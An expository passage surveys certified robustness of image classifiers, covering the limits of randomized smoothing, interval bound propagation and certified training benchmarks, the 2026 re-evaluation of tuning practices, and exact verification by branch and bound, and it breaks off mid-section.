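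Gaussian vote shares certify exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius r. Changing each of an image's d values by slightly more than r/√d gives a point outside that ball, so a better formula for converting the ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius wouldn't help. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms, but results published by three groups in 2020 make this look unlikely for ℓ∞ on large images.

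The results cover a family of norms written ℓp, in which a higher p gives more weight to the largest individual changes and ℓ∞ is the limit. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓp radius of ε, with p above 2, for every possible base classifier. They prove that in 99% of the pixels the mean squared noise must be at least a constant times

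d^(1−2/p) · ε² · (1−δ)/δ²,

where δ is the gap between the top class's score and the runner-up's. For ℓ∞, the first factor is simply d, so at a given δ the typical noise per pixel must grow in proportion to ε√d. This is the growth that the Gaussian conversion already requires. The bound loosens as the vote nears unanimity, because 1 − δ approaches zero.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise in each pixel is drawn independently from one distribution. They show that the largest certifiable ℓp radius then falls with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2−1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. The radius under Gaussian noise depends on d in essentially the same way, so other independent noise can improve little on it for large images. According to *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*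 (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022), Greg Yang and colleagues generalised the 2020 result.

These theorems limit what a verifier can prove when its guarantee must hold for every base classifier. They don't show that smoothed networks are fragile under ℓ∞ attacks, and they don't apply to verifiers that examine the network itself. The limits also tighten as d grows, so useful certificates can still be possible for small images. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43, which current methods can readily certify.

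It is less clear whether high dimension also limits ℓ2 certificates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues for noise that is symmetric about zero. The theorem bounds the ℓ2 radius by 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a share of the noise roughly equal to the top class's share of the vote. The paper concludes that the certified radius shrinks as the dimension d grows, but this follows only if the noise keeps the same length in higher dimensions. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ per pixel has a length of about σ√d, so the two square roots cancel and leave a bound of about 5σ in any high dimension. Read this way, the theorem adds little to the sampling ceiling.

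Cohen and colleagues have another reason not to worry about ℓ2, which is that a larger version of a picture tolerates more noise because its content is spread over more pixels. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so σ = 2 on the larger picture does about as much harm as σ = 0.5 on the smaller one. The certified ℓ2 radius can then be four times as large, but √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ guarantee is at best unchanged.

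*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects images into a space with fewer dimensions before adding noise. The projection discards directions in which natural images hardly vary but which an attacker could exploit. Changes in those directions can no longer affect the prediction, so the certified region becomes much larger. But the worst case under ℓ∞ need not improve, because brightening every pixel by ε produces a change of length ε√d, and a projection that preserves overall brightness leaves that length unchanged.

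### Certificates that use more than one vote

The impossibility results assume that the verifier knows little about the base classifier beyond its vote share. Ettedgui and colleagues argue that this limited knowledge is a flaw in current certificates, not in smoothing itself.

The number-line classifier from the previous section returns B only close to x = 0. At x = 0 with σ = 1, A gets 54% of the vote, the same share it would get with a straight cut 0.1 away. When the vote is repeated with σ = 2, A's share rises to 76%, whereas with a straight cut it would have fallen to 52%. The second vote rules out the straight cut, so the verifier can certify a larger radius. Accuracy doesn't change, because the smoothed classifier still uses σ = 1 for its predictions.

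Ettedgui and colleagues generalise this to any number of extra noise distributions. The verifier uses an extended form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma to find the worst base classifier that matches every measured share. They prove that, with enough distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the true worst case. They also prove that when the certificate uses only one vote, its lower bound on the vote after an attack can approach 0 in high dimensions while the true value is close to 1. Their example has noise spread evenly through a ball and a decision boundary shaped like a very sharp cone.

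To see whether this matters for real networks, they looked for CIFAR-10 pictures where the vote share rises as the noise widens, a sign that the single-noise certificate is too small. The vote share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified pictures. Larger certificates are therefore often possible, but this test doesn't measure how much larger they could be.

The obstacle is that the number of noise distributions in the general proof grows exponentially with d, which makes the computation infeasible for 3,072 values. Prior knowledge about the shape of the boundary can reduce the number sharply, but it is hard to obtain for a large network. Ettedgui and colleagues also describe earlier work that used other information. Certificates based on the full distribution of votes improved slightly on existing ones. Measuring how the vote share changes near the input made it possible to certify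 larger radii, but even the first derivatives require an extremely large amount of computation.

### Faster certificates and what they give up

The simplest way to save time is to stop sampling once more votes would barely change the radius. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow this, because it is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand. Václav Voráček's 2024 method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once, so the verifier can stop at any point and keep the guarantee intact. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it cut the time per picture from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. For networks trained on noise, certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of standard sampling at every radius they list. The saving is smaller when the sample limit is already modest. Park and colleagues found that, with a limit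 of 10,000 copies, two adaptive methods still used about 5,900 and 7,300 copies per CIFAR-10 picture on average.

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the 2026 method of Lin and colleagues, is faster still. It draws its votes from an approximation of the network and takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On the Raspberry Pi, it cut the time for one network from 690.9 seconds to 1.4. But its output may not be a certificate, for the reasons given in the previous section.

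RRISE, also from 2026, predicts the vote instead of sampling it for each new picture. Park and colleagues first collect up to 10,000 noisy votes for every training picture. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean picture alone. Because the surrogate can be overconfident, they compare its predictions with sampled lower bounds on a separate calibration set and compute a fixed deduction that covers most of the overestimates. If the surrogate predicts a share of 0.93 and the deduction is 0.05, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.88), or about 0.29 at σ = 0.25. Each new picture needs one run of the surrogate.

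RRISE was tested on four datasets of small pictures, the largest 64 by 64 pixels. Its share of pictures that were correct and certified at any positive radius came within 0.84 percentage points of the share for sampling with 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, RRISE reached 33.9% and sampling 34.8%, while an earlier surrogate method, published in 2024, reached 17.8%. Collecting the votes to prepare RRISE takes 500 million runs of the base network for CIFAR-10 alone. RRISE takes less total computation than full sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 certified inputs, depending on the dataset, and less than the adaptive methods on CIFAR-10 only after roughly 200,000.

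The guarantee is weaker than usual because, in the main experiments, the chance that a surrogate's bound is wrong can be as high as 25%, compared with 0.1% for Cohen and colleagues. Park and colleagues gave the sampling methods the same 25% allowance, so the comparison between methods is fair. They also test failure levels down to 1% and note that stricter levels increase the deduction and can shrink the radii. For sampling, the reduction is small. With 10,000 unanimous votes, going from 25% to 0.1% lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.64σ to 3.20σ.

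The other weakness, which matters more for security, is that RRISE's failure rate is an average over inputs from the same source as the calibration set, so it doesn't cover inputs an attacker chooses. In Cohen's method, the 0.1% limit applies to every input, because a certificate can fail only through bad luck in the verifier's own noise, which an attacker cannot know in advance. Park and colleagues acknowledge RRISE's assumption and suggest monitoring or recalibration if the inputs change. But the surrogate is an ordinary neural network that takes the picture without added noise as input, and an attacker could search for a picture on which it overestimates the vote and reports a radius that the smoothed classifier doesn't have.

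## Interval bound propagation and training for provability

Randomized smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so it needs thousands of runs per image and gives weak ℓ∞ guarantees on large images. The other main approach bounds how far an attacker could move each value inside the network. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest version, computes a lower and an upper bound for each value, layer by layer. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and its certificates have no statistical error because it draws no samples. On an ordinary network, the bounds are far too loose to certify anything useful. Researchers have mainly responded by training networks to have tight bounds, but these networks are noticeably less accurate.

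### Carrying intervals through a layer

A typical layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, Wx + b. This is an affine map. It then applies an activation function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Under an ℓ∞ threat model, each input value can lie anywhere in an interval with centre μ = x and radius (half its width) r = ε. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule for an affine layer:

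μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The centre moves exactly as an ordinary input would. The radii add up whatever the signs of the weights, because the attacker can push each input in whichever direction does the most harm. The ReLU is easier. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so an interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

Suppose pixel x1 lies in [0.5, 0.7] and pixel x2 in [0.3, 0.5]. The centres are 0.6 and 0.4, and both radii are 0.1. A neuron that computes h = x1 − x2 has centre 0.2 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so h lies in [0, 0.4]. These bounds are exact, since h is 0 when both pixels are 0.5 and 0.4 when they are 0.7 and 0.3. The ReLU leaves the interval unchanged.

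If two neurons both compute h and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is 0 for every picture. IBP gives it centre 0 and radius 0.2 + 0.2, so the interval is [−0.4, 0.4]. To reach 0.4, the first neuron would have to be at its maximum and the second at its minimum for the same picture, which can't happen. IBP allows this combination because it keeps only the endpoints for each neuron, not their shared dependence on the same two pixels.

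At the last layer, the verifier certifies the input if the lowest possible logit of the right class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class. Gowal and colleagues tighten this test slightly by merging the subtraction of logits with the last affine layer, so that weights shared by two classes cancel before IBP takes absolute values. The example still can't be certified. If the right class leads by 0.3 plus the difference between the two neurons, its lead is always 0.3, but IBP's lower bound on that lead is −0.1.

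The looseness compounds with depth. Take a layer that turns two inputs a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Applying it twice gives back a and b, so the true intervals after two layers are the ones we started with. IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at each layer and so doubles it every two layers. After ten layers, the bounds are 32 times too wide. Width makes the problem much worse. In a 64-neuron layer of the same kind, every neuron sums all 64 inputs with weights of 1/8 or −1/8, and applying the layer twice again changes nothing. IBP multiplies the radius by 8 each time, so six such layers make the bounds about 262,000 times too wide. (Large enough constants b keep all the values positive, so the ReLUs make no difference here.)

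Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. It produces layers with many weights of both signs, whose effects on a real picture largely cancel. IBP ignores this cancellation when it adds up the effects, so the intervals for the logits overlap heavily and IBP cannot prove that any class has the highest logit.

### Training on the worst-case bounds

Gowal and colleagues left the bound as it was and changed the network. The IBP endpoints are simple functions of the weights, so gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network by small adjustments, can shrink them like any other quantity. For each training picture, they form a set of worst-case logits, with the right class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is

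κ · ℓ(ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case logits).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is close to zero when the correct class scores far above the others and grows as its relative score falls. The second term is an upper bound on the penalty an attacker could cause by changing the input by at most ε.

Using this loss at full strength from the start fails because an untrained network's bounds are too wide to give much guidance. Gowal and colleagues found it necessary to start with ε = 0, where the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones, and raise ε slowly to its target, so that the weights can adapt while the bounds are still informative. They also lower κ gradually from 1 to 1/2, which shifts the emphasis from fitting the data to proving robustness. This improved clean accuracy. The final ε in training can be larger than the radius they later certify.

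IBP was fast. On a small network for MNIST, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with the earlier certified training of Wong and colleagues. IBP also beat Wong's method on most benchmarks, raising certified accuracy from 21.8% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and from 80.7% to 92.0% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. Wong's method stayed ahead only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

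Training also made the bounds tight. For the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of test images, while an exact solver given ten minutes per image certified only 32.0%. The difference was larger at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the solver 50.0%.

IBP training lowers accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and tested them at a perturbation radius of 1/255. Ordinary training gave 51% clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave 48%, and 30% under a PGD attack. IBP training gave 16%, with 9% under attack and 6% certified. The IBP network was the first with a meaningful deterministic certificate on that dataset, but its accuracy under an actual attack was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's.

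Researchers call this over-regularization. The worst-case loss penalises the network for impossible attacks, such as one that would give the two identical neurons in the example different values. To lower the loss, training has to shrink the network's weights or remove combinations of features that rely on cancellation, even where those combinations are harmless and help tell classes apart.

### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

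An obvious remedy is a bound that tracks cancellation. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, does this with linear relaxations. It bounds each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the neurons before it, then substitutes backwards through the layers until both bounds are functions of the input. In the example, both neurons become x1 − x2, the two expressions cancel, and CROWN returns exactly 0.

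CROWN loses precision only where a ReLU's input may be negative or positive. If x2 lies in [0.4, 0.6] instead, h lies in [−0.1, 0.3], and the ReLU bends inside that interval. CROWN bounds ReLU(h) above by the line 0.75h + 0.075 and below by the line h. The difference between two copies of ReLU(h) is therefore at most 0.75h + 0.075 − h, which reaches its maximum of 0.1 at h = −0.1. CROWN returns [−0.1, 0.1], and IBP returns [−0.3, 0.3].

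In practice, tighter bounds train worse networks, even though they penalise fewer impossible attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that this holds consistently for linear relaxations. It cites Nikola Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute the problem to discontinuities that tighter relaxations introduce into the loss and to the difficulty of optimising it. Sungyoon Lee and colleagues had pointed to smoothness, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives smoothness and continuity together as the accepted explanation.

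CROWN's lower bound on ReLU(h) can jump when a weight changes slightly. CROWN usually uses the line h as the lower bound when the interval for h extends further above zero than below it, and the flat line 0 otherwise. If h lies in [−0.2, 0.19], the lower bound is 0. If a tiny change in one weight widens the interval to [−0.2, 0.21], the line switches and the lower bound drops to −0.2. Gradient descent relies on small steps changing the loss slightly and in a predictable direction, which fails at such jumps. IBP's endpoints move continuously with the weights because IBP doesn't switch between lines.

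On this account, IBP outperforms tighter relaxations because it is easier to optimise, and its looseness is not itself an advantage. De Palma cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, as well as attempts to smooth the loss so that gradient descent works with those relaxations. An older compromise, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the output, and can switch to pure IBP as ε grows. Verifiers use the tighter bounds after training, when the network's weights no longer need optimising. The strongest verifiers combine these bounds with branch and bound, which splits a hard verification problem into easier ones.

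### Mixing attacks with bounds

An attack such as PGD finds a harmful image, and the loss on that image is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimises this bound, which produces networks that resist attacks but that verifiers fail to certify. IBP gives an upper bound, and training to minimise it produces networks that are easy to verify but classify poorly. Both bounds are quick enough to compute during training, and the methods that now lead the benchmarks use both.

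The most direct method, MTL-IBP, uses a loss of (1 − α) times the attack loss plus α times the IBP loss, with α between 0 and 1. CC-IBP combines margins before computing the loss. For each rival class, it takes the right class's margin under attack and the IBP lower bound on that margin, weights them by 1 − α and α, and adds them. If there are two classes, the right one leads by 2 under attack, and the IBP lower bound on its margin is −6, the two cross-entropy losses are 0.13 and 6.00. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages the losses to 3.06, while CC-IBP averages the margins to −2, which gives a loss of 2.13. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss, so a few very poor bounds affect the network less.

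SABR shrinks the region instead of mixing the losses. It runs an attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image. The box has radius τε, with τ below 1, and is positioned to stay inside the allowed region. Setting τ = 0 gives adversarial training, and τ = 1 gives plain IBP. Small boxes help because IBP adds proportionally less excess width at each layer when it starts from a smaller interval.

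None of these losses is a sound upper bound, so a branch-and-bound verifier, which is slower than IBP, has to produce the proof after training. The parameter α (or τ) sets the balance. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight of IBP in their own mixed loss on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 pictures in 200 classes, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more pictures correctly, but it collapsed once the bounds had too little influence on training.

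### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

In 2026, two papers used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher), to try to recover more of what adversarial training achieves. In both papers, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student, a small seven-layer network called CNN7.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that grows with the distance between the teacher's features (the values that enter the network's last layer) on the clean picture and the student's features on the attacked one. The same α that mixes attack and bound in CC-IBP also mixes the student's attacked features with their IBP bounds, so the student has to stay close to the teacher across the whole region. Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the extra term raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%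 and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy by a percentage point, and the change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error. Teachers with ordinary training produced worse students, which suggests that the robustness of the teacher's features matters as well as the teacher's accuracy.

Melis and colleagues apply distillation to the output in AD-CERT. The student is trained on attacked pictures to reproduce the class probabilities that the teacher assigns to the clean ones, while a separate IBP loss keeps the student verifiable. They suggest that this gives a gentler target. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin for the right class, whereas a teacher that gives the right class 90% and a rival 9% sets a target margin of ln(0.90/0.09), or about 2.3.

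The table lists clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent. All the networks are CNN7s.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
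| CC-IBP | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The first four rows come from the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, the next two from De Palma and the last from Melis and colleagues. Melis and colleagues also ran CC-Dist, with one shared teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and it certified 59.80% at 2/255. De Palma's own runs average almost five points more, so most of AD-CERT's lead in that comparison probably comes from the settings and the teacher. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow that lead.

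On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, randomized smoothing does about as well as certified training. For CIFAR-10 images, a certificate at ℓ2 radius 0.5 also covers an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255, so smoothed networks that certify about 63% of images at the ℓ2 radius certify at least as many at 2/255. Smoothing is much slower, but a decade of work on ℓ∞ has produced no clear lead over a method built for ℓ2, even at the radius where certified training does best.

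### The gap to adversarial training

At each radius, De Palma compared one CC-Dist network with its teacher. All figures are percentages. The attack figures use AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

| CIFAR-10 radius | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
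| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |

At 2/255 the trade looks reasonable. The certified network loses about seven points of clean accuracy and less than three under attack, and it has a proof for 64% of pictures. At 8/255 it loses 23 points of clean accuracy and mislabels almost half of all unmodified pictures, in a task with ten classes. Its accuracy under attack is
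proven for 36% of pictures, while the teacher reaches 42% without a proof. The comparison also favors certified training, because the teachers are small networks chosen to match their students, and the strongest adversarially trained models are much larger and more accurate.

Better verifiers would not close this gap. Averaged over six runs at 8/255, the CC-Dist networks withstand AutoAttack on 36.40% of images and are certified on 35.05%. The AutoAttack figure is an upper bound on true robustness, so a perfect verifier could add at most 1.35 points. At 2/255 it could add about six. The rest of the loss comes from the networks themselves, which are less accurate and somewhat less robust than their teachers. For the teachers, the verifier is the main limit, because it leaves nearly all of their apparent robustness undecided.

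Tiny ImageNet is a partial exception. The verifier certified 17.4% of its pictures for De Palma's adversarially trained teacher, which withstood AutoAttack on 34.17%. The radius is only 1/255, and bounds widen less over a smaller region. Melis and colleagues certified none of the first ten pictures for their own teacher on the same benchmark, but ten pictures are too few to contradict De Palma's figure.

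### The 2026 re-evaluation

All these comparisons depend on how well each research group tuned its methods. A training run has a dozen or more settings, such as the learning rate, the speed at which ε grows and the value of α, and researchers usually report the one configuration that compares best with earlier work. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that this practice is misleading because a method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and one configuration reveals little about that tradeoff. They compare whole Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

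Kaulen and colleagues trained the same CNN7 network with four methods (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) and chose all the settings together by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next configuration. Each method got three searches of 100 training runs on each benchmark. Exact verification of every network would have taken too much computation, so the search scored certified accuracy with IBP and CROWN bounds. They ran a complete verifier only on configurations from the resulting Pareto front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In most cases, this score ranked the networks on the front much as the complete verifier did. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, however, the rank correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better configurations there.

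From each front they picked configurations to set against the published ones. Those that correspond to the first four rows of the earlier table are, again as clean and certified accuracy:

| Method, retuned | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
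| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The older methods improved a lot. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to shifting gradually from clean loss to worst-case loss, a technique that Gowal and colleagues had used and later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. SABR gained more than eleven points of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

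The retuned figures also cast doubt on whether the 2026 distillation results are records. Retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% on Tiny ImageNet, more than either distillation method, and another SABR configuration matches CC-Dist at 2/255, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. Distillation still seems to help at small radii, where De Palma compared CC-Dist with CC-IBP under the same conditions, averaged six runs, and found an improvement larger than the variation between runs. Each of Kaulen and colleagues' figures comes from a single run, the best of 300, which may have been lucky, so they treat differences under half a point as insignificant. But careful tuning of an existing method can still gain as much as the one or two points that a new method adds.

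The search chose settings that give IBP more influence at 8/255 than at 2/255. For MTL-IBP, the configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list have an α of 0.001 or 0.002 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. Training with these values is mostly adversarial, although the IBP loss can be so large that even a small weight on it matters. At 8/255, the listed values run from 0.216 to 0.5, the highest the search allowed. SABR shows the same pattern, with boxes about 1% to 3% of the full size at 2/255 and 30% to 50% at 8/255. At the larger radius, a network apparently becomes provable only if the bounds dominate its training, and this brings back the over-regularization that the mixed losses had reduced.

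#### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the test set, which they call "clearly problematic". They did so because it seems to be common practice and they wanted comparable numbers. A test set is meant to show how a network does on images that played no part in its design, so choosing among hundreds of configurations by test score inflates the result. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and used the test set only at the end. The resulting fronts were worse than the original ones for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. But setting images aside can leave fewer to train on, which may explain part of the drop.

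Using the test pictures to choose a network makes its certified accuracy on them a less reliable estimate for new pictures, because the usual margins for sampling error assume that the test pictures played no part in that choice. Each proof still holds for its picture, and the certified accuracy is still a correct count for the test set.

#### The cost of the proofs

Verification was slow even for networks trained to be verifiable. On a current data-centre graphics card, the complete verifier took an average of 47 seconds per picture for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 52 for SABR, compared with 7 for plain IBP. At 47 seconds each, the 10,000 test pictures take about 130 hours for a single network. Verifying the selected networks took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR, several times the roughly 230 hours that each method's 300 training runs took.

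Most of this time went on a minority of hard images. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the fronts kept nearly the same configurations with slightly lower certified accuracy. They describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude, but the totals they report fell by a factor of six to seven. They urge researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using longer time limits to gain fractions of a point. Such networks would also suit anyone certifying inputs in a running system, where even 7 seconds is a long wait.

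#### Stalled progress at larger radii

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP offer the best certified accuracy at higher clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP do better at lower clean accuracy, but the differences are small throughout. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, retuned IBP reaches 94.00% certified accuracy and retuned MTL-IBP reaches 93.73%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal improvements since the first IBP-trained networks.

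The older figures support this. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2018, and AD-CERT certifies 35.8% in 2026. Over the same eight years, certified accuracy rose from 50.0% to 65.1% at 2/255, and from 6.1% to CC-Dist's average of 14.1% on downscaled ImageNet at 1/255. Even at a radius of 8/255, the change to an image is faint, and many papers on adversarial training use that radius as their standard test.

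De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, because distillation barely helped there and SortNet, a different type of network, does better. SortNet's architecture caps how fast its outputs can change. It reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy at 8/255. It does much worse than the mixed methods at 2/255, where it certifies 56.94%, and on Tiny ImageNet, where it certifies 18.18%.

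## Exact verification and networks with bounded sensitivity

Certified training leaves the final proof to a complete verifier, and in the 2026 re-evaluation by Kaulen and colleagues, this step took far longer than the training. No known algorithm settles every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some researchers have made complete verification much faster. Others avoid it by building networks whose outputs can change only slowly as the input changes, so computing a certificate takes only one division.

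### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces. If we know whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network reduces to a single weighted sum per class, like the two-pixel classifier. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising such sums, can then find the smallest margin an attacker could cause. Interval bounds settle some neurons in advance. For example, a neuron whose input lies in [0.1, 0.5] always passes it on unchanged. A neuron whose input lies in [−0.1, 0.3] is undecided, so we have to check both cases. With k undecided neurons there are up to 2^k cases, which is about a billion when k is 30.

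A clever verifier might not need to go through all these cases, so the count alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every network would also give fast methods for thousands of famously hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". A ReLU network can encode the puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron

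ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so it needs a second part to detect them. The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive everywhere in between. Add up the first kind of term over all clauses and the second over all variables, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums zero. A verifier that could always quickly find such an input, or rule it out, would solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

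NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. The leading verifier in the previous year's competition solved all 100 puzzles in the same benchmark.

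### Branch and bound

That verifier is α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2026. It combines the linear relaxations of the previous section with branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The earlier example of two identical neurons, ReLU(h) minus ReLU(h) with h in [−0.1, 0.3], shows how the two work together. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.05 plus this difference, so its true lead is always 0.05.

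1. With CROWN's original lines, 0.75h + 0.075 above and h below, the lead could be as low as −0.05, so there is no proof.
2. The line h was an arbitrary choice, because αh is a valid lower bound for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. At α = 0.75 the two lines run parallel, 0.075 apart, and the bound on the lead improves to −0.025.
3. The verifier splits the problem into h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0. In the first case both neurons output 0, and in the second both output h. The difference is 0 either way, so the lead is 0.05 and the proof is complete.

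No further tuning in step 2 could have avoided the split. The tightest convex region around one ReLU is a triangle, with the upper line as one side and the two pieces of the ReLU as the others. At h = 0 the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.075. A method that treats the neurons separately has to allow one to be at the top of that range while the other is at the bottom. Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this limit applies to a family of neuron-by-neuron relaxations. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound the family allows on real networks. It was only slightly better than the bounds from fast methods, and most of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack remained. Closing the gap requires either case splits or constraints that tie several neurons together.

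The β in the verifier's name is the multiplier it uses to enforce a split. Suppose that in the branch h ≤ 0 the lead is 0.2 − h. The bounds still cover pictures for which h is as high as 0.3, so the lowest lead appears to be −0.1. Because h is negative or zero inside the branch, adding βh for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the lead there, so the minimum of 0.2 − h + βh over the whole region is a sound lower bound for the branch. With β = 1 this minimum is 0.2, which is exact. This method replaces a slow linear program for each branch with a calculation that a graphics card can run on many branches at once.

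If a branch remains open, the verifier splits another neuron and continues until it has proved every branch, found an adversarial example or run out of time. Splitting neurons in a good order can close many branches early. Davis et al. (2026) studied lookahead, which tests the effect of candidate splits before choosing one, and found consistent speedups in two verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN team also adds cutting planes, which are constraints linking several neurons, and uses mixed integer programming on smaller networks.

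### What the verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. They award 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and deduct 150 for each wrong answer. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally cannot total more than six hours.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give α,β-CROWN's results on each benchmark. Four of them show how size affects the outcome:

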